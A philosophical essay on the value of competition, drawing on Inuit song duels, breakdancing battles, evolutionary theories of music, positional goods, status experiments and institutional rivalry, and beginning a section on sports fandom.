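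Being in the right did not guarantee victory. *Conflict Management in a Modern Inuit Community* (Briggs, 2000) says that Inuit song duels in general allowed no arguments or rebuttals and concealed the real reasons for the quarrel. Whoever presented their ambiguous songs most effectively won. Singers in Ammassalik do seem to have answered each other, since Plantin studies their defences and counter-attacks. But even with replies, a singing contest is a poor way to find out who wronged whom. Duels were probably useful because they let two people attack each other in public without killing each other, and gave their neighbours a way to end the matter. The 1984 article reports that violence within the community had risen alarmingly over the previous two decades, as the old society changed. That fits the idea that duels kept the peace, but it is weak evidence because so much else had changed.

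Without the opponent, the singer would still have the drum, the dance and the jokes. Greenlanders also drummed for entertainment, and today people mostly see drum dancing in organised performances. A singer can even tell a story about a duel. One song in another film from Ammassalik, by Mogens Jensen, Bang and Olsen (1976), describes a drum fight between two birds. But without an opponent, the singer has no one to accuse and can't settle a quarrel.

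### Breaking battles

Breaking, often called breakdancing, began among young people in the Bronx, New York, in the 1970s. In a battle, two dancers or two crews face each other. A DJ picks the music, and the dancers don't know in advance what it will be. One dancer performs a round of footwork, spins and freezes (poses held on the beat), usually for less than a minute, and then an opponent responds. At the Paris Olympics in 2024, judges compared the dancers on technique, range of moves, execution, musicality and originality. Dancers often mock each other with gestures while they wait, and they look down on anyone who copies another dancer's moves.

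Unlike a tennis player, a breaker isn't allowed to hinder the opponent, so a dance battle is a competition with little conflict apart from the mockery. A song duel is closer to pure conflict because the singers are already enemies and attack each other personally in front of people they both know.

Breakers often dance without an opponent, either taking turns in a circle called a cypher, where there are no judges, or rehearsing a routine for the stage. Nearly everything judges look for in a battle can appear there too, except perhaps one dancer's reply to another. Suppose one dancer ends her round with a difficult freeze, and her opponent begins his by dropping into the same freeze and calmly checking an imaginary watch. Only people who saw her round would understand the joke. Two friends could trade moves like this without trying to beat each other, as jazz musicians trade phrases, so the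 art may need only a partner who responds. But friends might not respond with as much effort or cheek.

### The parity argument

People who think competition is pointless tend to say that it takes a great deal of effort, that it produces little and that humans like it only because it once helped their ancestors. Much the same seems true of music. Savage, Loui and colleagues (2020), in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, quote Charles Darwin's remark that making and enjoying musical notes are not "of the least use to man" in his daily life. An orchestra may rehearse for days to make sounds that are gone two hours later. Yet few people would give up music after thinking about it. This suggests an argument from parity:

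1. Music and dance cost effort, produce little beyond the performance and may have evolved as signals between rivals.
2. Music and dance are valuable in themselves all the same, and most people would keep them on reflection.
3. So an activity can have all these features and still be valuable in itself and worth keeping.
4. So anyone who thinks that competition lacks such value must point to something else that is wrong with it.

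The argument answers certain objections to competition but gives no reason to value it. Plenty of activities are demanding and useless without being any good, such as Joe's grass-counting. Someone who thinks music is good only for the pleasure it gives might also reject the second premise, but he should then judge contests by the same standard and keep the enjoyable ones.

### Did music begin as a signal between rivals?

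The claim about evolution is the least certain part of the parity argument. Hagen and Bryant, in *Music and dance as a coalition signaling system* (2003), start from the problem of choosing allies. They imagine a group that moves into a river valley where two groups of about equal size are bitter enemies. Whichever group the newcomers join will dominate the valley, so both want to impress them. The newcomers can easily count each group's members, but they will find it much harder to tell whether those members will stay together and act together in a fight.

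A complicated song and dance would help outsiders judge how established a group is. Performing it well takes months of practice together, so people who joined forces last week can't do it, but an audience can tell within minutes whether a performance is good. Hagen and Bryant say the signal is credible because groups that have practised longer tend to have been together longer, not because music itself takes effort. A good performance would attract allies and warn off enemies.

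Some other animals use group calls in this way. When researchers played recordings of roaring lionesses, unfamiliar males were more reluctant to approach three voices than one. Human examples include a battle in the 1720s, described by a Cree man who lived with the Blackfoot, in which the enemy sang and danced before sitting down behind their shields. In Fiji, villagers practised a dance almost every afternoon for two or three months before an important event. The Inupiaq of northern Alaska held dance contests between communities, and most of the songs and dances were funny. Hagen and Bryant connect the humour with an old belief that a smiling visitor can't be seeking revenge in a blood feud.

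They also ran an experiment with 159 students in California. Each student heard one of three versions of a one-minute song for drums, bass and two guitars. In the first version, the instruments played in time with each other. In the second, each instrument came in 60 milliseconds behind the one before, and the third contained scattered timing mistakes. The students rated the music and answered questions about how good a coalition the musicians would make. On a scale from 3 to 21, they gave the music an average of 14.5 when the instruments were together and 12.4 when they were staggered. The version with scattered mistakes averaged 13.8. Contrary to the prediction, this was not significantly worse than the first version, though only 22 students heard the one with mistakes.

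Students who rated the music highly also tended to think the musicians would make a good coalition. The correlation was 0.53, and it remained at 0.48 when Hagen and Bryant controlled for how nice the students thought the musicians were. This is decent evidence that listeners judge a group by how well it plays, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone's ancestors chose allies this way. The theory that music creates bonds could also explain the result, since we might expect people who are close to play well together.

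In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two rival theories side by side, with dozens of commentaries. In *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow, Bryant and Hagen extended the earlier idea and argued that music evolved as a credible signal between coalitions and also from parents to infants. An adult singing to a baby can't be talking to someone else, so the song shows the baby that it has the adult's attention. On this theory, performing together shows that a group is already united, rather than creating that unity.

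Savage and colleagues argued that music helps to unite people. A steady beat and repeated patterns let many people predict what comes next and move or sing together, which feels good and leaves them fonder of one another. Apes form bonds by grooming, which takes too long in a large group, whereas dozens of people can sing at once. Savage and colleagues think that the first music may have been a cultural invention, and that natural selection then favoured musical ability because people who were good at music formed more and better bonds.

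The two theories are partly compatible. Savage and colleagues accept that music can signal as well as bond, and they propose to test whether playing in time has more effect on how closely bonded people seem or how good a coalition they seem. Among the commentators, Bowling, Hoeschele and Dunn (2021), in *Progress without exclusion in the search for an evolutionary basis of music*, called signalling a strong contender but thought its defenders had no good reason to exclude the alternatives. Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, thought both sides were too quick to dismiss the possibility that music is partly a by-product of other abilities. Dunbar, writing later in *The origins and function of musical performance* (2023), regards bonding as the main function and coalition signalling as derived from it.

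Both theories include rivalry. Savage and colleagues grant that bringing some people closer together shuts others out, as with the haka, a Maori dance that New Zealand's rugby team uses to bind its players together and intimidate the other side. So the parity argument doesn't depend on Hagen and Bryant being right about everything, but its first premise should keep the word "may".

### Debunking by origin

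If people love music because their ancestors used it to frighten enemies, someone might conclude that this love is a leftover that gives no one today a reason to value music. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning evolutionary debunking, and Guy Kahane set out its structure in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The first premise is causal, for example that people believe contests are good because that belief helped their ancestors reproduce. The second is that natural selection would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified unless something else supports it.

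Even if this debunking argument works, it only takes away some of the evidence that contests are good, namely people's enthusiasm for them. It doesn't show that contests are worthless.

It is also hard to debunk the love of competition without debunking other values, since natural selection presumably shaped people's love for their children and their dislike of pain too. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), used evolution's influence on values to argue against the view that there are truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. She argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to those truths, and concluded that value depends on what people value. If she is right, the evolutionary origin of a taste for rivalry is not a defect, because there is no independent truth about value that the taste could have missed.

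On a theory like Brandt's, the test of a desire is whether it survives when the person learns where it came from. Music lovers who read Hagen and Bryant seem to go on listening to music, and a breakdancer may be delighted to learn that warriors danced at their enemies. A taste for singing insults about the next village is less likely to survive if it rests on a belief that the people there are stupid, because the singer may learn that people nearly everywhere believe this of their neighbours.

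An origin in rivalry doesn't give an activity value either. Male lions kill other males' cubs, and this isn't good just because it helped lions reproduce. Anyone who defends competition because it is natural would have to defend jealousy and revenge on the same grounds. A behaviour's evolutionary function may also be unrelated to a person's reasons for doing it. Someone dancing alone in her kitchen isn't trying to attract allies, even if dancing evolved because it helped her ancestors do so.

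### Where contests differ from music

So far the parity argument has held up, but critics of competition have better things to point to than its cost and its origin.

A good breaking battle needs two people who are trying to win, but it doesn't need a loser. If the judges' votes are lost after a superb battle, the dancers may be annoyed, but most of what made it good has already happened. A critic could say that all the value lies in the dancing and none in the battle, since a choir can sing beautifully, and breakers can dance in a cypher (an informal circle), without anybody losing. But the superb battle was good partly because both dancers were trying to win, and that didn't depend on the result. For the duelling singers, a result has a practical use, because their quarrel may stay open if their neighbours never reach a verdict.

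In both music and dance battles, many people can share the pleasure of a performance, but victory can't be shared. Any number of people can enjoy a recorded song without leaving less of it for others, and a million can watch a breaking final. Only one dancer can win that final, but first prize in a piano competition is as scarce as an Olympic medal. Music seems easier to share when listening to it is compared with winning a dance battle. At a song duel, the whole audience could share the laughter, but the person they were laughing at probably couldn't. Music's pleasures aren't open to everyone either. The rugby players facing a haka are not supposed to enjoy it, and the Nazis used music in warfare.

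The most serious difference is that winning frustrates another person and enjoying music usually doesn't. Wanting to win needn't involve malice, as with the tennis player who wants to beat his friend. A breaker may hope that her opponent dances the best round of his life and loses narrowly. But in a song duel, much of the point is to make the opponent look ridiculous. Harsanyi would exclude the singer's delight in the humiliation, and probably much of the audience's, since they are laughing at a real person's shame. He would still count their enjoyment of the wit and drumming, and the relief when the quarrel is over.

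A defender might compare the mockery in a battle to a harsh chord that sounds ugly alone but improves the piece of music. That may be right, since wholes can be worth more than the sum of their parts. But a person has feelings, unlike a chord, and might mind being mocked in front of a crowd.

Because of this difference, the parity argument can't give contests the same standing as music. Anyone who defends a contest has to justify the loser's disappointment, while playing the flute for pleasure needs no such justification. Nguyen's justification works well for breaking, because a dancer who came for the struggle got it even if he lost. It is less convincing for song duels, because at least one of the singers may have wanted revenge or safety rather than a struggle. Song duels do have an excellent practical defence, since ridicule is much better than murder. But someone who accepted that defence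 could happily give up the duels and keep the songs once there was a less humiliating way to settle quarrels.

### Did competition give people their values?

Some people defend competition by pointing to what it has produced. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk responding to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, that kindness itself came from competition. The essay's worry, applied to AI, is that if huge numbers of AI systems competed for resources, those that gave up any advantage for something they valued would lose to those that didn't, until eventually none valued anything except growth.

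Millidge replied that living things have long faced this sort of pressure without all becoming the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others do better by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Such competition also shaped humans. People who band together can defeat people who fight alone, so Millidge thinks competition favoured affection and friendship. He thinks it also favoured anger and envy, because angry people punish cheats and envious people resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour.

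By his own account, this happens only when the competitors are roughly equal in power, can gain from dealing with each other, and are likely to meet again and remember what happened. They must also be able to communicate and to cheat, but unable to calculate exactly when cheating will benefit them. If they could calculate that, they would not need a general rule against stealing. AI systems might not meet these conditions. For instance, if they could read each other's minds, they might cooperate perfectly and not need many of the values people now hold.

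In comments on the talk, one reader objected that evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts that differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another doubted that machines' affection for each other would extend to humans, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead, however well they cooperated.

Carlsmith is more pessimistic about where competition leads. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, he distinguished two dangers. The first is an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so can in principle agree to stop. The second, which is harder to solve, is a competitor whose values give it an advantage. His example is "locusts", beings that want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anybody who wanted to use the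 galaxy for something else would refuse to do that, and might fall behind. The locusts have no reason to agree to a limit, because they want to burn galaxies.

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against values like these, though he feared the tyranny and stagnation it could bring. He also thought a world of locusts might not be entirely bleak, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that intelligent is conscious.

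Millidge and Carlsmith disagree about what competition tends to produce, but neither argues that it is good in itself. Nothing in Millidge's talk suggests that the world would be worse if kindness had arisen without generations of hunger and killing. Someone can be grateful for what her ancestors' struggles gave her without wanting to repeat them. Both also discuss competition that nobody agreed to enter and that can destroy the losers, whereas a breaker who loses a battle can enter another.

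Carlsmith mentions that a person could value strength and power for their own sake, but he dislikes the idea and sets it aside. Valuing strength and power would still be different from valuing a contest, since locusts would be glad to find a galaxy undefended, while a breakdancer would be disappointed to turn up to a battle and find no opponent.

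## Social rank, jobs and other scarce positions

A breakdancer who loses a battle can dance again the next evening, but someone who misses out on a job may be unable to pay the rent. People clearly have a reason to compete when the prize is a job, a home or a place at university, but it is harder to tell whether the competition has any value in itself. A society might need a contest that everyone in it hates, because not everyone who wants a job can have it.

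### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). It now usually means goods whose worth to their holder depends on how much of them other people have. A loaf of bread feeds a hungry man equally well whether or not his neighbours have bread, but a house is the biggest in the street only until someone builds a bigger one. Hirsch compared the pursuit of positional goods to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which helps one person see better but helps nobody if everyone does it.

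Rank is wholly positional, but most goods are only partly so. The knowledge gained from a degree keeps its value however many other people have one. The degree also gives its holder an advantage over job applicants without one, but that advantage disappears once they all have one. Scarce goods needn't be positional at all. Two patients who need the only available kidney can't both have it, but it would do either of them just as much good if the other had one too.

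Suppose Priya and Tom are equally good candidates for a job that is worth $40,000 to either of them. The employer will toss a coin, so each can expect $20,000 on average. Then a college starts selling a $5,000 certificate that teaches nothing useful but impresses the employer. If only Priya buys one, she gets the job and comes out $35,000 ahead, while Tom gets nothing. If both buy one, the employer goes back to tossing a coin and each can expect $15,000. Priya does better with the certificate whatever Tom does, since she can expect $35,000 instead of $20,000 if he goes without, and $15,000 instead of nothing if he buys one. The same is true for Tom, so both buy one, and together they spend $10,000 without changing either's chance of getting the job.

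In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), Robert Frank, another economist, treats much ordinary spending as an arms race of this sort. One of his examples is the bull elk, whose huge antlers help him fight other bulls for mates but slow him down among trees when wolves chase him. If every bull's antlers were half the size, the same bulls would win the fights and all of them would be safer. But if only one bull had smaller antlers, he would probably leave no calves.

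Unlike elk, people can agree on a limit. A rule against certificates would leave Priya and Tom each $5,000 better off without changing their chances. Such a rule saves less if the spending produces something besides rank. If the certificate taught skills worth $2,000, the waste would be $3,000 each, and if it taught skills worth more than $5,000, there would be no waste.

More candidates can mean more waste. If each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, the formula economists use to predict bids implies that two people will together spend half of what the prize is worth, and ten will together spend nine-tenths.

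### Do people want to be ahead of others?

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how much people care about position in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. Half chose the first world, giving up $50,000 a year to earn more than other people. Solnick and Hemenway asked similar questions about other goods and found that position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

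People give up nothing when they make an imaginary choice, and they may want a high relative income for what it buys. Only a few houses have a view of the sea, for example, and the highest bidders get them. Solnick and Hemenway told people that money would buy the same amount in both worlds, but those who had looked for a house may have found that hard to believe.

In 2005 Francisco Alpízar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman published a similar study of students in Costa Rica. Most of the students cared both about how much they had and about how it compared with what others had. Position mattered more for cars and houses than for holidays and insurance, but it mattered somewhat even for insurance, which few people display to others.

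Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001) reports an experiment in which groups of four people won real money by betting, and the experimenters gave some of them extra, unearned money. Each person could then pay between 2p and 25p for each pound of other people's money they wanted to destroy, but they couldn't keep any of it. Nearly two-thirds of the participants destroyed some, and together they destroyed about half of all the winnings.

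Some participants may have destroyed other people's money to gain rank. Someone with £10 who pays £1 to destroy £4 of another person's £12 ends up ahead by £9 to £8, although together they have £5 less. But many participants, especially those who had received no extra money, seemed to care whether the other person deserved what he had, and may have thought they were correcting an unfair result. Others may have expected to lose their own money and taken revenge in advance.

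Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009) found that people will destroy each other's money even without that excuse. Players were put in pairs and could destroy their partner's money, but gained nothing by it. When some money also disappeared by chance, so that victims couldn't tell whom to blame, players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. They did so far less often when the victim would know and could retaliate.

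Knowing their rank may also lead people to make decisions that leave them worse off. Fredericks (2018), in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, cites an experiment by Nick Feltovich and Ourega-Zoé Ejebu in which people decided how much to save and spend over a simulated lifetime. Those who learned how they ranked against others tended to save too little and earn less overall.

These experiments are better evidence that people care about relative standing than of why they care. The reason matters for an idealised account of human values. Harsanyi left out spite when he added up preferences, so he would ignore the pleasure of destroying a stranger's money. He would find it harder to justify ignoring the preference of people who chose to earn $50,000, because they may not have wished anyone harm.

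### A wish that wealth can't satisfy

Phil Goetz, the critic of CEV who thought that some wants require eternal conflict, based an argument on the wish for rank. He had been reading the memoirs of film people who could afford almost anything. Some wanted things they could enjoy in private, such as a collection of beautiful cars. Others most wanted to be more important than other people, and cared less about having a yacht than about having the longest one. Someone who loves a car for its features can be just as happy if everybody has one, but someone who wants to have the best car can't.

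Goetz asked what an AI could do if its task was to give everyone what they value. With enough wealth it could supply cars, but it couldn't make everyone superior to everyone else. In a group of ten, the person at the top outranks nine others and the person at the bottom outranks nobody. On average, each person outranks four and a half others, no matter how rich the group becomes or how well the AI runs it.

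Goetz also tried to rule out the obvious ways around this. He argued that people don't want status only for what it brings them, because some who could exchange it for other things prefer to get more of it. An AI could teach people to want something else, but then it would be correcting their values instead of satisfying them. It could also give everyone the feeling of being on top, but Goetz rejected this because he thought that actually being above others was part of what people valued, and the feeling alone wouldn't provide that.

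Goetz is right that rank is zero-sum, but the benefit and harm people get from it needn't be, just as the pleasure of winning a match needn't equal the pain of losing it. If being last hurts people more than being first pleases them, they may be better off not knowing the ranking. A rich and peaceful world also offers things other than rank, so someone at the bottom of its ranking could be much better off than a medieval king, and might well agree that he was.

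Each person's wish to be first conflicts with everyone else's, so these wishes wouldn't cohere in Yudkowsky's sense, and CEV would give an AI no reason to put anyone in particular on top. People might agree more on how to treat those at the bottom, since anyone who could end up there has a reason to want it to be bearable, though people already secure at the top may not find this persuasive.

### Many ladders

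A common reply to Goetz is that people can be ranked in more than one way. One person can be the best pianist in town, another the best cook and a third the best programmer. In the comments on *Values Weren't Complex Once*, a reader and the essay's author disagreed about whether this helps. The essay claims that once people's basic needs are met, they come to want more varied and arbitrary things, and so find more to disagree about. The reader replied that they mostly want status, and that this desire is as basic as wanting food. The essay's author suggested that people could find niches, such as being the best left-handed pitcher in minor-league baseball. The reader answered that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero.

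That would be true if everyone cared equally about every ranking. But, as another comment on the essay suggests, someone who thinks up a position that he cares about more than other people do can gain more than they lose. Suppose Clara cares more about gardening and her neighbour Dev cares more about chess. Clara has the better garden and Dev is the better player, so each wins one ranking and loses the other. If each gains 5 points from winning at their favourite pursuit and loses 1 point from losing at the other, they are both 4 points better off. If they cared equally about the two pursuits, each would gain 5 points and lose 5.

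This works less well for people who want recognition. If only Clara cares about gardens, other people won't mind having worse ones than hers, but they won't admire hers either. People also see some competitions as more prestigious than others. The world's best player of an obscure video game may know that most strangers would be more impressed by the hundredth-best tennis player.

### Smaller communities

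In a small community, a person can get recognition without impressing the whole world. Yudkowsky suggested something like this in *Dunbar's Function* (2008), one of his essays on Fun Theory. He cited Robin Dunbar's estimate that people can keep up about 150 relationships, and argued that they are badly suited to comparing themselves with the most successful of several billion. They might be happier in groups small enough for each person to make a noticeable difference.

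The essayist Gwern makes a similar argument in *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*. He imagines a single worldwide culture that judges people only by how much money they have earned, where the average person is miserable because he compares himself with billionaires. In the real world, a programmer can avoid this by caring only about what other programmers think, or only those who use the same programming language. Someone who becomes an English Wikipedia editor has a few thousand rivals instead of 300 million.

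Gwern quotes two people who think that having several rankings also makes people less violent. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, drew this conclusion from work with gang members in Oakland. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that if another driver insults him, he can remind himself that he is a professor at Harvard, whereas a man whose only source of worth is his status on the street might pull out a gun.

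But small communities may not create any more status than large ones. Gwern admits that when a culture splits, the available status may be divided too, so that being first among fifty people feels much less important than being first among millions. He also says he would be content at the bottom of the Wikipedia community as long as he knew where he stood. If so, he mostly wants from it a place among people who know him, and the size of the group matters more than his rank.

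Small communities also look less secure once we idealise the people in them. A man who is proud to be the best singer in his village may never have heard the singers elsewhere, and Brandt would want him to hear them. If he is still proud afterwards, he probably wanted to matter to his village. If he isn't, his pride depended on village life keeping him from learning how good other singers were.

### Wanting to be the only one

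Fredericks would rather change the desire than find more ways to satisfy it. She calls a desire "exclusionary" if satisfying it makes it logically impossible for anyone else to have what the person wants, as that person describes it. Wanting the highest mark in the class is exclusionary, but wanting full marks isn't. The description matters because two students can both want to do well in a test, one to confirm that she understands the course and the other to beat her classmates.

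She argues that exclusionary desires and competitive institutions support each other, so the harm competition does is a reason to reduce the desires as well. She relies on Kohn's case against competition and on later studies that link competition to cheating among students and corruption in business. This evidence is indirect, since she knows of no research on exclusionary desires themselves. Some of the harm may come from high stakes rather than from people's wish to be first.

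She also argues that exclusionary desires are ungenerous. Generous people like others to have good things, but someone who wants to be the only person with a certain good in effect wants everyone else to go without it. For example, a chess player's wish to win comes true exactly when a wish for her opponent to lose would. Fredericks therefore calls the two wishes functionally equivalent, and doubts that the wish to win is any more generous.

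This is hard to reconcile with what Fredericks says about descriptions. She thinks a parent's wish to quit smoking to protect the children is morally better than a wish to quit to avoid yellow teeth, although quitting satisfies both. If the description matters there, it should matter in chess too, since a player can want to win without malice towards her opponent.

Fredericks considers the objection that people would achieve much less if they didn't want to be the best. She replies that Marie Curie's desire to know the truth and Jonas Salk's desire to protect the public from polio were probably motive enough. She also thinks some of the most valuable goods, such as knowledge, health and justice, don't need to be scarce. When one person knows something, others can still know it too, and often find it easier to learn.

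Fredericks's argument leaves room for sport, because she thinks athletes can play for fun, to beat their personal best or to meet a fixed standard. She takes no position on whether competitive activities have intrinsic value, but she denies that exclusionary desires could be its source, because they motivate only some of the people who take part. That reason seems inadequate, since one match may be good partly because both players want to win, even if other matches are good for other reasons. A striving player also needs to want to win while the match lasts, or there is no struggle. Fredericks would keep exclusionary desires where losing them would sacrifice something at least as important, so a defender of tennis could ask for an exemption.

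She doesn't think we should usually blame people for such desires, partly because they can't get rid of them at will. As a graduate student, she wanted to finish her PhD faster than her peers, and she went on wanting this even though she thought it was fairly stupid. Yudkowsky's procedure would probably discount a desire like this, since she would rather not have had it.

### Institutions that pit people against each other

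People who don't want to beat anyone may still have to do so to get what they need. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, argues that the rules are often to blame for this, rather than scarcity. If two patients need the only available kidney, the hospital could hold a lottery or make them play tennis for it. One of them goes without either way, but only the tennis match makes them struggle against each other. The same is true of positional goods. If a town gave out its houses by lottery, the biggest house would still bring status, but nobody could do anything to take it from anyone else.

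Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each gets tenure, a permanent post, if she makes a significant contribution to her field. The department then changes the rules so that only the one with the more important contribution gets tenure. Each has a 50% chance under both the old and new rules, and the department could afford to keep both. Hussain thinks the change wrongs them, because every paper one professor publishes now makes the other less likely to get tenure, and each has a powerful reason to publish anyway.

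Several more familiar complaints don't seem to explain what is wrong with the new rules. Hussain thinks the two professors could object to them even if they were such good friends that they never became hostile. The rules aren't unfair, since both professors have the same chance and the department judges them on relevant grounds. It also makes no difference whether the professors meet. In one version of the example, they work on different floors and know each other only by the whoops and sobbing that come through the ventilation.

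Inequality is a more promising explanation, since only one of them can succeed under the new rules. Hussain responds with a different contest. A professor who outperforms her colleague in both research and teaching gets tenure alone. If each does better in one of the two, the department asks the dean to keep both, and the dean is equally likely to keep both or neither. For evenly matched professors, there is a 25% chance that both get tenure and a 25% chance that neither does. The chances are the same if each professor only has to meet a standard, and has a 50% chance of meeting it. Equal results are just as likely in the contest, but each professor's good work still counts against the other.

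Hussain's own explanation is that colleagues, neighbours, spouses and fellow citizens ought to care about each other's successes and failures in certain parts of life. He considers an institution defective if it gives them serious reasons not to care, controls access to important goods and is hard to leave. A couple can play Scrabble to decide who washes the dishes, but something has gone wrong if the loser has to give up a career when they have children. Fellow citizens should care whether others can get things that almost anyone needs, such as liberty, opportunity and income. Hussain therefore objects to making health care depend on having a job when there are fewer jobs than people who want them.

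There may be a simpler explanation of what is wrong in the physics department. The old rules let a professor go home once she has done enough, but under the new ones, how much is enough depends on how much her colleague does. Like Priya and Tom with their certificates, she may have to work much harder for the same chance of success. Hussain could still be right about estrangement, since two friends might have a complaint about the contest even if it required no extra work. But the extra work probably explains part of why his example is so convincing.

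He suggests two ways to reduce the rivalry. One is to take certain goods out of competition. Under California's 1960 plan for higher education, the top 12.5% of public high-school students were eligible for the University of California and the top third for the state university system, while any adult resident who could benefit was eligible for a community college. Students still competed for places at the more selective colleges, but they didn't have to compete for the chance to attend college. The other way is to lower the stakes, for example by guaranteeing everyone basic health care and limiting how much better the care that comes with a good job can be. People could then compete for bigger houses without threatening each other's access to basic care.

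### If another method worked equally well

Most people who defend competition for jobs do so for its results. They think it gives people a reason to develop their talents, helps employers find good candidates and moves land and machinery to firms that can make better use of them. Hussain accepts that competition can do all this. Friedrich Hayek argued in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968) that nobody knows beforehand who will do something best, and that competing is a way to find out.

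Hussain answers the objection that restricting competition would cost too much by arguing that extra output doesn't justify every arrangement. It would be wrong, for example, to exclude women from positions of authority even if this made everyone richer. He adds that people also have a reason to work hard if they must meet a fixed standard, and that some methods select qualified people without a contest, such as conscription by age and fitness. He argues that competition can also be wasteful, as when it leads to advertising that informs nobody and degrees that people collect only to get ahead of one another. He points to European social democracies, which restrict competition and still do well in science and business, but admits that how much any particular change would cost is an empirical question.

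There is a limit to how much rivalry a better method could remove. If one post is certain to be filled, the candidates' chances add up to 100%, so anything one candidate does to raise her own chance lowers somebody else's. With a fixed number of posts, we have to choose between rivalry and a method that candidates can't influence, such as a lottery. The physics department avoided this choice only because it had the money for a second post. Hussain also lists the MacArthur "genius grants" as selection without competition, but if the number of grants is fixed, one scientist's brilliant year still lowers another's chance of getting one.

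Suppose, though, that an assessor could tell from an hour's conversation who would do a job best, and that people still developed their talents as much as they do now. If 20 applicants currently spend 30 hours each on forms, tests and interviews, they would save 580 hours in total, and the same person would get the job. If rejection hurt about as much either way, the contest would be worth keeping only if taking part was worth more than the time and effort it took. It often is for friends who play tennis, but very few people would apply for a job because they enjoy applying.

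There would still be reasons to keep the contest. An assessor who decided everyone's career would have a frightening amount of power, whereas today someone whom one employer dislikes can try another. Some people also enjoy auditioning or chasing a sale, and are proud of having beaten strong candidates. The worry about power is important, but it concerns the effects of removing competition rather than whether competing is good in itself. People who enjoy competing could do so in games, where losing doesn't take away anyone's livelihood.

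### Rank and esteem

Some people who seem to want rank may really want esteem, the good opinion of others. Only one person in a group of ten can come first, but all ten can think well of each other. Fredericks gives the example of a child who doesn't want her sister to get a present at her birthday party. Adults try to show children like her that they can be loved and valued even if somebody else gets a present. Gwern thinks everyone needs to know that somebody thinks well of them, and a single friend could provide that.

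Yet people don't always treat esteem as something everyone can have. In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, praise from a supervisor was one of the things for which position mattered most. This may be because people learn nothing from praise that everyone gets. If a manager calls all ten of her staff brilliant, she gives none of them a reason to think their work is good. But praise can be informative without being scarce. A music teacher who praises pupils only when they play a piece well can still praise every pupil who does so. Attention is scarcer than praise, because a teacher's time is limited.

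A man who wants a promotion could find out why by comparing two offers with the same salary and power. In the first, he has a higher title than his colleagues, but they privately think he doesn't deserve it. In the second, he has the same rank as his colleagues, and he and they admire each other's work. If he prefers the second, he wanted the title as a sign of esteem, and reflection might well remove his interest in rank.

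If he prefers the first offer, he wants rank for its own sake, and no society could satisfy everyone like him. A society could still satisfy some of them, because people who don't care about rank lose nothing by having less of it. But those who want rank might not get much satisfaction from outranking people who don't mind.

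## Sports supporters and loyalty to a side

A football supporter can care as much about coming first as a person who wants to outrank his colleagues, even though he doesn't play and, unlike that person, stands to gain nothing such as a prize or promotion. He may also have no quarrel with the people on the other side. Supporters of Manchester City and Manchester United live in the same city, accept the same rules and want the same trophies. Members of a political party may value its cause, the company of other members or both, and it is hard to tell which. A football supporter often has no cause, so his loyalty is a good test of whether taking sides has any value apart from what the sides disagree about.

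Some clubs stand for something beyond sport. Archer and Wojtowicz, in *Why It's OK to Be a Sports Fan* (2024), cite Barcelona, which has ties to Catalan nationalism, and Celtic, which an Irish Catholic priest founded to raise money for poor immigrants in Glasgow. But many people support a club only because they grew up near it.

### What supporters get from a side

Supporters get company and a connection to a place. Archer moved to Tilburg in the Netherlands for work, began supporting the local team, Willem II, and came to feel more at home there. Robinson (2013) mentions civic pride, comradeship, and the pleasure of losing oneself in a singing crowd.

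They also share a history, much of it miserable. Manchester City spent the 1998–99 season in the third tier of English football for the first time, and an average of 28,261 people still came to watch, more than twice as many as for any other club in the division. In 2014 the anthropologist Martha Newson surveyed supporters of Premier League clubs and found that those of the less successful clubs felt closer to each other. They were also more likely to say they would give up their lives to save a fellow supporter. Newson and her colleagues think that suffering together creates the bond. Losing may also drive away supporters who weren't devoted to begin with.

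Many supporters value having a rival too. Dutch television shows matches between Celtic and Rangers, the two big Glasgow clubs, but no other Scottish football. Archer and Wojtowicz think people abroad watch more for the rivalry between the supporters than for the play. When the pandemic kept crowds out of the grounds, players and television viewers complained that the matches weren't the same, and some clubs played recordings of their supporters singing.

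Archer and Wojtowicz argue that results really matter to supporters, because supporters form a community around wanting their team to win, so the community succeeds when the team does. They are answering fictionalists, who think fans only imagine that winning matters. But people could also form a club around hoping for snow at Christmas. If it snowed, the members would get what they wanted and might have a wonderful party, but most of the value would be in the party, not the snow.

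### Partisans and purists

In *The Ethics of Supporting Sports Teams*, Dixon (2001) distinguishes the partisan, who is loyal to a team because of a personal connection or mere familiarity, from the purist, who supports whichever team he thinks shows the game at its best. Dixon originally argued that partisans are better than purists because they have the virtue of loyalty. A purist who drops a team when it starts playing badly resembles a friend who disappears when you lose your job.

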